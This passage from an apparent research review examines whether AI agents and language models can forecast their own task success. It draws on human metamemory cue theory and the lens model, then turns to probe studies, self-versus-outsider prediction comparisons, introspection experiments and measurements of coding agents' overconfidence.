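The agent's forecasts have an AUROC of 0.675, and the outsider's have 0.775. Both have the same information, and the whole difference comes from how they weigh it. Recalibration that keeps the forecasts in the same order can't close this gap.

With real forecasts, researchers have to estimate the weights. Leipold, Schnuerch and Bröder describe the usual method, which fits two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the outcomes and one to predict the person's judgments. The correlation between the two sets of predictions is the matching parameter, G. In the example G is 0.50 for the agent and 0.99 for the outsider. (Leipold and colleagues warn that fitting separate regressions for each person ignores the clustered structure of the data.)

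The full lens model equation also allows for information outside the list of cues:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the outcomes, and Rₛ measures how well they predict the forecasts. C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. If an agent had private knowledge of its chances, C would be positive, because its forecasts would be accurate in ways the listed cues don't explain. But C would also be positive if the researchers had left out a cue that anyone could see.

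An outside statistical predictor fitted to a long record derives its weights from the cues' validities, so its G should be close to 1 as long as new tasks resemble the old ones. An agent's weights may not match the validities as closely, so it would need either additional cues or well-learned weights to keep up.

### A cue that raises confidence and nothing else

People also rely on cues that tell them almost nothing. Rhodes and Castel (2008), in *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information*, had 20 students study nouns, half in 18-point type and half in 48-point type. The students forecast that they would recall 61% of the large words and 49% of the small ones. Their actual recall of the two did not differ. (Later research did find a small real effect of type size on memory.)

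The illusion was hard to remove. Students still showed it after a first test that should have taught them that size didn't matter. It shrank to 3.5 points when the words came in related and unrelated pairs, because relatedness is a much better cue and moved forecasts by 49 points. In another experiment, Rhodes and Castel told students that size does not affect memory, and a gap of 3.6 points remained. Only 17 of the 54 students said afterward that size had influenced them, but the others' forecasts showed about the same gap. People can evidently use a cue without knowing it, so an agent's explanation of its forecast might also be a poor guide to what produced it.

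Rhodes and Castel think that large words seemed easier to remember because they were easier to read. When they printed words in alternating capitals ("PiAnO"), which made even large words hard to read, size stopped affecting people's forecasts of what they would remember. Psychologists still debate how much such forecasts depend on ease of processing and how much on beliefs about memory. A German research project concluded that ease of processing does contribute (summarized in DFG's *Metamemory and processing fluency*).

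### One cue, for oneself and for someone else

Even if self-forecasts and outside forecasts both come from cues, they could differ because people notice different cues in themselves and in others. Koriat and Ackerman (2010), in *Metacognition and mindreading*, examined this with study time. Forty students studied word pairs at their own pace and watched a video of another student doing the same, with half studying first and half watching first.

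Students who forecast for themselves first put their chance of recall at 75% for pairs they had studied quickly and 54% for pairs they had studied slowly. This was sensible, since they later recalled 83% of the quick pairs and 72% of the slow ones. Students who watched the video first barely used study time as a cue. They put the other student's chance of recall at 58% for quick pairs and 54% for slow ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But students who had already done the task themselves predicted 70% for the other student's quick pairs and 53% for the slow ones.

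Doing the task seems to have taught them a cue they could then apply to someone else. If AI evaluators learn the same way, they might judge a transcript better after attempting similar tasks themselves, provided that what they learned stays in their context.

A second experiment used randomly paired words, so that no pair was obviously easier than another. Study time then stopped predicting recall, which was 48% for quick pairs and 47% for slow ones. Students still forecast 65% for the quick pairs and 55% for the slow ones. They had carried the cue into a setting where it no longer worked. (All 50 students said they had based their own forecasts on how related the words were.)

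These experiments compare the cues people use and can't show who forecasts better. Koriat and Ackerman cut the video at random into clips of five or ten seconds, so the student in it had no real results to predict.

### Cues for an agent

Koriat's three classes carry over to coding agents fairly naturally.

| Class | Word pairs | Coding agent | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Relatedness of the words | Wording of the task, size of the repository | The agent and anyone who can see the task |
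| Extrinsic | Number and length of study periods | Tools, step limit, token budget | The agent and the outsider, if someone tells them |
| Mnemonic | Ease of reading, speed of recall, earlier recall | Fluency of the output, steps taken, errors seen | Mostly anyone with the transcript |

As the last row shows, observers can't see a student's sense that an answer came easily, but they can see most of an agent's counterparts to that experience in its transcript. Anyone who reads the transcript can count the steps and find the error messages. Whatever the network computes without writing it down remains private, though a researcher with access to token probabilities or activations can measure some of it.

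In Koriat's experiments, people adjusted their predictions for the difficulty of the material but not enough for the conditions of study. *The Ease of Processing Heuristic and the Stability Bias* (Kornell, Rhodes and colleagues, 2011) notes that people often ignore such extrinsic cues altogether. If agents do the same, doubling an agent's step limit would raise its success rate more than its forecast. The agent would then become less overconfident, or even underconfident, without having learned anything about itself.

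The number of steps an agent takes is an ambiguous cue. Twenty steps could be failed attempts to run a test, which suggest trouble, or careful checks of a finished patch, which suggest thoroughness. Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006) found the same ambiguity in people's study time. Forecasts fell with study time when learners had spent longer because the material was difficult, and rose with it when they had chosen to spend longer on important items. Koriat, Nussinson and Ackerman (2014), in *Judgments of Learning Depend on How Learners Interpret Study Effort*, led people to interpret study time either way, both for themselves and for another learner. An agent and an evaluator could similarly read the same long transcript and move their forecasts in opposite directions.

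Fluency is the most doubtful part of the analogy. In people it is a reasonable cue, since, as Koriat (2008) showed, they remember easily learned items better. But a standard language model does about the same amount of computation for every token, whether the problem is easy or hard, so it isn't clear that anything in it corresponds to effort. A high probability on each token is the nearest measurable equivalent, and such probabilities may reflect how conventional the wording is more than whether the work is right. Nor does a model need to experience ease for ease to mislead it. A polished patch could raise its forecast simply because polished patches usually work in the text it learned from. (Plausible-looking patches are a likely cue in forecasts made after a run, and timestamps and complexity labels are likely cues in forecasts of duration.)

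For this reason, most researchers define the cues by their effects on a model's output, without reference to experience. Experiments can then test the theory's claims without settling whether models feel anything. But such experiments can't show that a model reaches its forecast the way a person does. Liu and colleagues report calls for more formal comparisons between models and people, since models might be imitating only the surface of human self-assessment.

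### Models whose judgments lag behind their knowledge

If the direct-access view is right, a model that learns new facts should also change its estimate of what it can answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested this with seven open models from 2024, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They asked each model whether it could answer a factual question and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its forecast. Then they fine-tuned the model on factual answers and asked again.

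All seven models answered more questions correctly after the training, but in six of them the forecasts became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In one 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 12 points while AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519. Further training on the judgment itself raised AUROC above its original level in every case.

The fall in AUROC is evidence against any mechanism that automatically keeps a model's forecasts matched to what it knows. It is weaker evidence about how the models forecast before the training, because fine-tuning on answers may have made them worse at answering yes-or-no questions in general. Koriat's work motivated Fu and colleagues, but they say their training method doesn't validate his account.

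Consistency is one cue that models could be using. A model that would give the same answer on nearly every attempt is usually right, but it may also be repeating the same mistake. Yax and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to forecast their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions similar to the training data, the forecasts tracked accuracy. In other domains, they tracked how consistent the model's answers were, whether or not those answers were correct. Such training may therefore leave a model unable to anticipate its confident errors on unfamiliar tasks.

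Consistency is hardly private, because an outsider could measure it by sampling several answers from the model. It may also not account for everything in a model's stated confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), which checked claims in generated biographies, stated confidence was informative in both models tested. Agreement between samples was a poor substitute because the samples often repeated an error. However, rewording the request without changing its meaning changed the stated confidence enough to alter decisions that depended on a threshold.

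Other results conflict on how much information about correctness remains after researchers account for the obvious cues. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model lowered its confidence when information was missing but not when the evidence conflicted. Even after adjustment for evidence strength, evidence quality and prompt format, its confidence was 5.15 points higher on correct answers. That difference would appear as a positive C in the lens equation, which could mean either private knowledge or an unlisted cue. The model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.873, but this figure is imprecise because the model made few errors.

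*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found no such remainder in a task where models had to remember where an item came from. Across 72,000 ratings, confidence depended far more on which model gave the rating than on anything else, and correctness on a given trial did not predict confidence once other factors were controlled. Correctness did predict confidence in an easier version of the task, with no delay between an item and the question.

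A drop in a model's confidence can be useful without involving self-knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a model can become more reliable by giving lower confidence to questions that look hard. An outside evaluator can do that equally well from the question alone.

### Expert and layman personas

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, produced an effect similar to the type-size illusion in language models. They told models to answer questions as an expert, a layman, or a person of a particular race, gender or age. The models' confidence followed the stereotypes while their accuracy stayed the same, so the persona was an invalid cue that still affected their forecasts.

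The models were Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all released between March and May 2024. Current models may respond less to personas, and the questions involved no long tasks or tools. The result still matters for agents because developers routinely begin an agent's instructions by telling it that it is an expert engineer. If the effect persists, that line could raise the agent's forecasts without improving its work. An outside evaluator that never sees the line would be unaffected, though its own instructions might contain a similar one.

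Xu and colleagues also found that models were less overconfident when they stated their confidence in one prompt and answered in a later one. A cue-based explanation is that a finished answer looks plausible to the model that wrote it, as Kadavath and colleagues had found with older models, so forecasting first avoids a misleading cue. But a finished answer can also contain valid cues, such as a visible contradiction, so whether an agent should forecast before or after seeing its own work depends on whether the misleading or the valid cues affect its forecast more.

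### Recognizing a cue and using it

A model can identify a valid cue and still fail to use it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, October 2026) tested the two abilities separately in 13 models, using 500 constructed scenarios. In the central test, two sources disagree about a fact. One has been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate session, which claim the model supported. Then they swapped the two records and checked whether the model's choice of claim changed.

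| Model | Identified the better record | Choices moved by the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All five models could nearly always identify which source had been more reliable, but the effect of that knowledge on their choices ranged from complete to none. The records had little effect on GPT-5.4's choices, but whether the reports came from independent observations shifted them by 70.2 points. One older Qwen model's choices shifted by 43.7 points depending on the order of the reports, an irrelevant cue.

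The weights on the cues could be changed. In two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, restating the relevant facts just before the decision increased the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points in one and from 4.6 to 13.6 in the other. Arranging the facts by source added little. Adding an explicit rule for weighing evidence brought the effect to about 65 points in both. In a smaller model with 9 billion parameters, none of these changes made the records affect the decision.

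Zhang and colleagues studied choices between conflicting reports, and most of those choices had no single correct answer. The larger effects therefore aren't necessarily better, and none of the models was forecasting its own success. But the result raises a problem for any plan to improve self-forecasts by showing an agent its past results, because the agent might state its success rate on similar tasks perfectly and still give the same forecast as before. The students Buehler and colleagues studied likewise described their past record and still forecast too optimistically.

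### Asking about effort instead of confidence

If a model has useful cues but weighs them badly when it states its confidence, other questions might bring out the information. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with 12 models and 38 tasks, from coding and mathematics to translation and moral judgment. After each task, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things: effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to its goals.

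Reported effort and ability were usually at least as good as confidence at predicting failure. On hard tasks, the best single rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 0.067 AUROC in proprietary models and 0.089 in open ones, though some of that gain may come from choosing the best of several ratings after seeing the results. Effort was also less overoptimistic than confidence. Ratings of feelings, such as pleasantness, helped very little on their own.

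On hard tasks, a plain average of the ratings had an AUROC about 0.1 lower than confidence alone. But a gradient-boosting model, which learns from past results how much each rating should count, beat confidence by 0.107 in proprietary models and 0.169 in open ones. This fits the lens model well, because the ratings contained information about success that the models' own confidence did not fully use, and an outside predictor with access to past results could extract it.

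Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether the models' effort ratings reflect real self-monitoring. A model could instead rate its effort by how hard the question looks or how long its answer is, and another model could use the same cues. The study has no outside rater, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities. The tasks were also mostly short questions, so the results may not carry over to an agent that has been working for hours.

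### Changing a cue while success stays fixed

Correlations can show that forecasts vary with a cue, but to show that a forecaster uses the cue, researchers have to change it. An experiment on agents would change one cue without changing the chance of success, then compare how much the agent's forecast and the outside evaluator's forecast shift.

Suppose researchers pad a repository with files that the task never touches, run the agent many times on both versions, and find that it succeeds half the time on each. If the padding lowers the agent's forecast from 80% to 65% and an outsider's from 55% to 50%, both are using repository size as a cue, and the agent's forecast is three times as sensitive to it. The agent's forecast is also closer to the actual 50% success rate, but only because it responded to padding that had no effect on success. Average overconfidence alone therefore can't show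 how a forecaster reaches its estimate.

Checking that the success rate stayed the same takes many runs. If the rate is near 50%, a 95% interval of plus or minus five points around the difference requires about 770 independent runs of each version. For forecasts made during a run, researchers can use fewer runs by copying the transcript at some point, changing one detail in the copy, and asking for a forecast from each version. The real run continues from the original, so both forecasts concern the same run and outcome.

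However, a shift in the forecast is not necessarily a mistake. If researchers delete error messages from the copy, a sensible forecaster should become more optimistic, because runs with fewer errors usually succeed more often. The experiment measures the cue's utilization, but to judge whether the forecaster relies on the cue too much, researchers also need its validity, which they have to estimate from unedited runs.

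The persona study has the right structure for short questions, because confidence changed while accuracy did not, but it had no outside forecaster. Researchers could also hold success at zero by choosing questions that a model gets wrong on every attempt, then check whether its forecasts still rise with the consistency of its wrong answers. Such a rise couldn't reflect better chances of success, but it would still be only a correlation, because some other feature of the questions could raise both the forecasts and the consistency.

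Researchers can also do the reverse by changing something that does affect success, such as the step limit, and checking whether forecasts change accordingly, as Koriat did with study time. If an agent has real access to its own chances, its forecasts should change with the step limit but not with the padding.

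## Whether a model knows something about its own success that another model cannot learn

A positive C in the lens model could come from private information or from a public cue that researchers forgot to list. Comparing two models can distinguish these explanations without a list of cues. Researchers train model A and another model, B, on a record of A's successes and failures, then ask both to forecast A's results on new questions. B can learn any cue available in the record, including ones that no one has thought of. If A still forecasts better, it probably has privileged access, meaning information about itself that B can't get from the same record.

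*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger. People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behavior, while everyone else has to infer it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether language models have anything similar.

### Two models and one record

The comparison can mislead if B is more capable than A. Suppose both models see A's answer before they forecast. If B knows the correct answer to a question that A got wrong, it only has to notice that A's answer is different. B then forecasts A's results better than A does, even if A has some private information. Showing both models only the question removes most of this advantage, because neither has an answer to grade.

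Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran both versions with two open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects, Qwen answered 83.5% of the questions correctly and Llama 78.3%. The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own graded answers to about 10,000 questions and, separately, on the other model's graded answers to the same questions. They then tested the forecasts on about 3,500 new questions. Each forecast was the probability that the model gave to "yes" when asked whether the named model's answer was, or would be, correct.

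Given only the question, Llama forecast its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen forecast Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues highlight this near-tie, but it is limited evidence because forecasting that Llama would be right every time would have scored about 78.3%, slightly better than either model. AUROC is more informative here because a constant forecast scores only 0.5.

| What the forecaster sees | Forecaster | AUROC for Llama's results | AUROC for Qwen's results |
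|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Llama | 0.747 | 0.732 |
| Question only | Qwen | 0.753 | 0.763 |
| Question and answer | Llama | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| Question and answer | Qwen | 0.875 | 0.838 |

When the models could see the answers, Qwen forecast Llama's results far better than Llama did, as expected of the more knowledgeable model. With the answers hidden, Llama trailed Qwen by only 0.006 in forecasting Llama's results, while Qwen led by 0.031 in forecasting its own. Averaging each model's lead on its own results cancels out general forecasting skill and gives self-forecasts an advantage of about 0.013, the same as the average for the two models that Kadavath and colleagues compared in 2022.

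The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models that Xiao and colleagues tested gives 0.009 and 0.005. All of these averages are positive, but sampling error could produce differences of this size with 3,500 questions. They are also far smaller than the 0.20 to 0.26 by which these AUROCs exceed chance. When they could see the answers, Llama and Qwen were worse at forecasting their own results than each other's, by about 0.02 on average. This is probably because models tend to judge their own answers plausible, as Kadavath and colleagues found.

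Fine-tuning might have hidden an advantage that models have in predicting their own success, so Xiao and colleagues also compared five small models without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B predicted each of the five models' results with the highest AUROC. It scored 0.794 on its own results and 0.844 on those of Mistral-7B, which scored only 0.633 on its own results.

### Records from other models

If forecasts rely on public cues, one model's record should also help forecast another model's results. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training one copy of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including Qwen3-8B itself. They compared it with eight other copies, each trained on one model's record and used to forecast only that model's results. The copy trained on all eight records forecast every model's results better, by 0.041 AUROC on average. Even on Qwen3-8B's own results, it scored 0.867, while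 the copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record scored 0.835.

The general version was trained on about eight times as many graded answers as each specialist, so some of the gain may come from the amount of training. But most of the extra answers came from other models, and they would have helped little if success depended mainly on private features of each model.

The general version also forecast the results of Phi-3-mini, a model whose record it had not been trained on, with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a specialist trained on that record. Knowing which model had answered added little. In a variant that was given only the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847.

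Changing the questions had a larger effect than changing the model. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the general version separated right answers from wrong ones as well as a specialist trained on TriviaQA did. However, its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the specialist. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031. An outside evaluator may therefore be able to rank a new agent's tasks by likelihood of success before the agent has any record, but it would still need some results on the new kind of task to calibrate its probability estimates.

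### Questions where only one model succeeds

If model B predicts model A's success as well as A does, A may still have private information. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) notes that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which can hide a model's real advantage in predicting its own success. The paper tested this with linear probes instead of asking the models for forecasts.

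A linear probe takes the activations that one layer of a network has computed for a token, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Researchers choose w and b to fit questions whose outcomes they know, without changing the model. Because a probe is so simple, it can forecast well on new questions only if the information it uses is easy to extract from the activations.

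Ashuach and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. For each model, they fitted probes to forecast its success before it had written anything. One probe used the model's own activations at the end of the question, and the others used the activations of other models given the same question.

On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no general advantage in forecasting its success. On factual questions, only Gemma-2-9B was easier to forecast from its own activations, and Gemma's activations were usually the best outside source for forecasting the other two models. On math, an embedding model, which turns text into numbers and doesn't answer questions, worked as well as the model's own activations.

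But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. A probe that perfectly predicted B's success from B's activations would therefore be right about A on about 80% of the questions, without using any information specific to A. B's private information about itself would substitute for A's, and a test on all the questions would show little difference between the two as predictors of A's success.

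Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the same probes but scored them only on questions where one model was right and the other was wrong. On factual questions, the probe on the model's own activations did better than the outside probes in all nine combinations of model and dataset. It closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. With a 32-billion-parameter model added as another outside source, its lead was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC.

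For math there was no such advantage. The best outside probe did as well or slightly better on competition problems, and outside probes mostly did better on grade-school word problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on facts depends on what a particular model memorized, while the difficulty of a math problem lies in its structure, which any model can detect. Consistent with this explanation, the self-advantage on facts was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, where models retrieve what they have memorized.

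The advantage on facts is real but weak. The published differences imply that even the probes on a model's own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on the disputed questions. The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. The probe learns from the full set that signs of B's success predict A's success, but on the disputed questions A fails whenever B succeeds. The gap is evidence that models carry some information specific to themselves, but it overstates how much that information would improve forecasts on an ordinary mix of questions.

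Much of the information the probes used was also fairly superficial. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained new probes on the activations from those words. On factual questions, the new probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. A familiar name is a cue in Koriat's sense, and the names that are familiar differ somewhat from model to model.

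Nobody has run this test on coding agents. Recalling the arguments of an obscure function is similar to answering a factual question, while tracing a bug through several files is closer to doing math. If the analogy holds, agents may have a small private advantage in forecasting their success on the parts of a task that depend on memory.

### Predicting behavior instead of success

Much of the debate about privileged access concerns what a model will do rather than whether it will succeed. An agent may know which file it will edit without knowing whether the tests will pass. Studies of how well models predict their own behavior are therefore indirect evidence about forecasts of success, but they include the best-known result in favor of privileged access.

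*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models about short outputs they had not yet produced, such as whether the next number they would give in a sequence would be even. Without training, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own behavior and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new datasets, Llama predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. When further fine-tuning changed a model's behavior, its predictions changed to match, although that training did not describe the new behavior.

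Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself, working out its answer internally and then reporting a property of that answer. A network could do this for a single number or the first few letters of a reply, but not for an agent's run, because the outcome depends on files and test results that the agent hasn't seen yet. In the same study, models struggled to predict their behavior on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story.

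The main objection to this study is that A resembles itself more than B does. If two models would continue a sentence differently, each one's guess about a typical continuation will probably be closer to what it would write itself, even if neither examines its internal state. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, measured this effect in 21 open models. They compared the probabilities each model gave to two sentences, one grammatical and one not, and separately asked the model which sentence was better. They then checked how closely each model's stated judgments matched its own probabilities and those of the other models.

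The more alike two models were, the better one model's judgments matched the other's probabilities. Once Song and colleagues accounted for this similarity, a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start training, which makes them nearly ideal outside evaluators of each other.

This result makes Llama's lead weaker evidence of introspection, since Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides their access to Llama's internal state. It doesn't refute the earlier result, because Song and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues had also found little evidence of introspection before fine-tuning.

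*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fine-tuned comparison on more varied behavior. The researchers looked for odd responses to real user prompts and found which changes to the prompt would remove them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in 1 of 30.

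The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change a model's behavior. They trained one copy of each model on about 24,000 examples about itself and another copy on the same number about the other model. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the transcripts but had no training on either model's record, did about as well or slightly better.

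Li and colleagues had earlier found a self-advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, predicting whether removing a hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. Privileged access may be fragile, or models may need to learn the general pattern of a varied task before they can use any private information. If the second explanation is right, a much larger training set could still reveal an advantage.

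*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering 12 models from six labs, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. It measures how often each model behaves in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer when a user pushes back, and tests whether the model can predict these rates for different situations. When a model saw its own measured rates in other situations, its predictions correlated with its behavior at 0.19 on average. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same history, scored 0.28, a difference of about 0.10 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19).

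The analyst may have predicted better partly because it was more capable, since several of the models were smaller. Blandfort and Pawar also made a comparison that avoids this problem by keeping the predictor the same. Models predicted their own behavior from their own history no better than they predicted another model's behavior from that model's history. Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" also worked as well as asking it about itself. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their answers correlated only slightly more with their own behavior (0.27) than with other models' behavior (0.25).

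One of the nine evaluations comes close to testing forecasts of success, because models predict the share of exam questions they will answer correctly in each subject. Models that saw the exact questions predicted their own pattern of strong and weak subjects with a correlation of 0.43. The average of the other models' actual scores correlated with that pattern at 0.83. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation between subjects was specific to a model, so there was almost nothing for a model to know about its own pattern that other models' scores would not show. Up to 97% of the measurable variation in agents' compliance with company policies was specific to the model, but the models predicted that poorly too.

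Models did predict less harmful behavior and higher exam scores for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they had only a description of the situation, they understated their own rate of harmful behavior by 0.15 relative to their predictions for AI agents in general. People made the same kind of error when they forecast that they would buy more daffodils than their peers.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did find an advantage, using explanations instead of predictions. A model might decide that a patient probably has heart disease and explain why. A separate model then predicts what the first would say about a slightly different patient, with or without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

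gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Another test replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations helped more in all five model families tested, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from the other families.

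Some of the advantage may come from hidden reasoning that the model could draw on when it wrote its explanation, but the Gemma 3 models don't produce such reasoning and still had an advantage of 1.7 points. A bigger problem is that the outside explainer had never seen the first model's record. It explained its own answer, which it may have reached for different reasons from the first model's. A model that links age with heart disease may mention age in its explanation and also weigh age in its next answer, simply because the same association affects both. Mayne and colleagues show that explanations carry information specific to the model, but an outsider might learn the same thing from a few dozen of the model's past answers.

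### Information in the network and information in the forecast

Probes can show that a network contains information about its own success, but not that the model's stated forecasts use it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* fits probes to activations recorded before a model starts to answer math and coding problems. The probes forecast success much better than features of the text such as question length and word frequencies. On problems that people had also attempted, the activations indicated how hard a problem was for the model, which differed from how hard it was for humans, and the difference grew when the model reasoned for longer. Using the probes to choose which of several models answered each math problem beat the best single model and cut costs by up to 70%.

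Probes can also estimate whether an agent's finished run succeeded. Mammen and colleagues tested three small open models on command-line, database and Python tasks of up to ten turns. One probe averages the model's activations at the end of each action. Its AUROC ranged from 0.650 to 0.842 and exceeded that of the best token-probability method in eight of nine comparisons.

These probes were compared with weak outside predictors. Text features and token probabilities leave out most of what another language model could learn by reading the task or the transcript, and neither study fitted probes to a second model's activations. Ashuach and colleagues found that a second model's activations usually did just as well on full test sets. The probes may therefore have picked up mostly public information about how hard the task is or how the run is going.

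Asking a model directly can miss much of the information it has about its own success. When Xiao and colleagues asked Llama3-70B whether its exam answers were correct, the probability it gave to "yes" had an AUROC of 0.584. After they trained it on its own record, it reached 0.788. Some of that improvement may come from learning which questions it tends to get wrong, and some from learning to use information it already had.

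*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives four criteria for counting a model's self-report as introspection. The report must be accurate. It must also depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. That dependence must run inside the network, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just produce a word that the state makes more likely.

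An agent that lowers its forecast after seeing three failed tests in its transcript would not meet these conditions, however accurate the forecast was, because it inferred its chances from text that an outsider could also read.

A model that infers something about itself from its own output can easily seem to be introspecting. For example, after writing a sentence, a model can sometimes tell that its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, was high. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a follow-up in which a model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models did.

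To test for real introspection, Lindsey recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey then asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both released in 2025, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was added at the best layer and strength. They did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so some internal information reaches a model's reports, though unreliably.

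Nobody has yet shown that stated forecasts of success draw on the information that probes find. Researchers could test this by keeping the transcript unchanged, shifting an agent's activations along the direction w that a probe uses, and asking for a forecast. If the forecast didn't change, the agent would be relying on other cues. If the forecast did change, researchers would still have to rule out that the shift had made the agent more inclined to say high numbers.

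An outsider who has the model's weights can also get any information that a probe can read. They can run the transcript through a copy of the model, record the activations and apply the probe, without asking the agent for a forecast. The information is therefore hidden only from outsiders who see only the text. That includes most users of commercial agents, because the leading companies don't release their models' weights. Those companies could fit probes themselves and give users the forecasts.

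But access to activations doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe another model's activations in words or as labeled features. Claude predicted the effects of prompt edits on Gemma-3-27B with an AUROC of 0.814 from the transcript alone and 0.808 to 0.812 when it also had one of the tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with one of them. The tools usually described the edited part of the prompt and the resulting behavior, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. A probe fitted directly to success and failure avoids that problem but, like any other statistical predictor, needs a record of past results.

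## How well agents forecast success before, during and after a run

Most people who use a commercial agent can't train it on its own record or fit a probe to its activations, so they can only ask it how likely it is to succeed. Two studies asked coding agents this at several points in a run. In both, the forecasts were much too high and ranked tasks by likelihood of success moderately well at best. The studies differ on whether confidence rises or falls during a run. One reason may be that Barkan and colleagues asked the session doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked fresh sessions of the same model.

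### Before the run

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues showed 1,140 short Python tasks to models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. They told each model to estimate its chance of solving each task in one attempt, without solving it, and warned that failing after a confident forecast would have serious consequences. Every model still overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning their forecasts were better than chance at separating the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

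Claude models became steadily less overconfident as their general capability rose, and their AUROC appeared to improve too. Llama and GPT models showed no trend with capability. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

The models made these forecasts with hidden reasoning switched off, so the results may understate how well a model forecasts when it can think through the task first.

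Kaddour and colleagues gave their forecasters harder tasks and more information. They drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which the average fix changes 107 lines across four files. Before each forecast, a fresh session of the model could search the code and its version history. The table gives the mean forecast and the AUROC at each point, with each agent's actual success rate at the top.

| When the forecast was made | GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) |
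|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70%, AUROC 0.62 | 99%, AUROC 0.53 | 64%, AUROC 0.64 |
| 25% of the way through | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| 50% | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| 75% | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After the run | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
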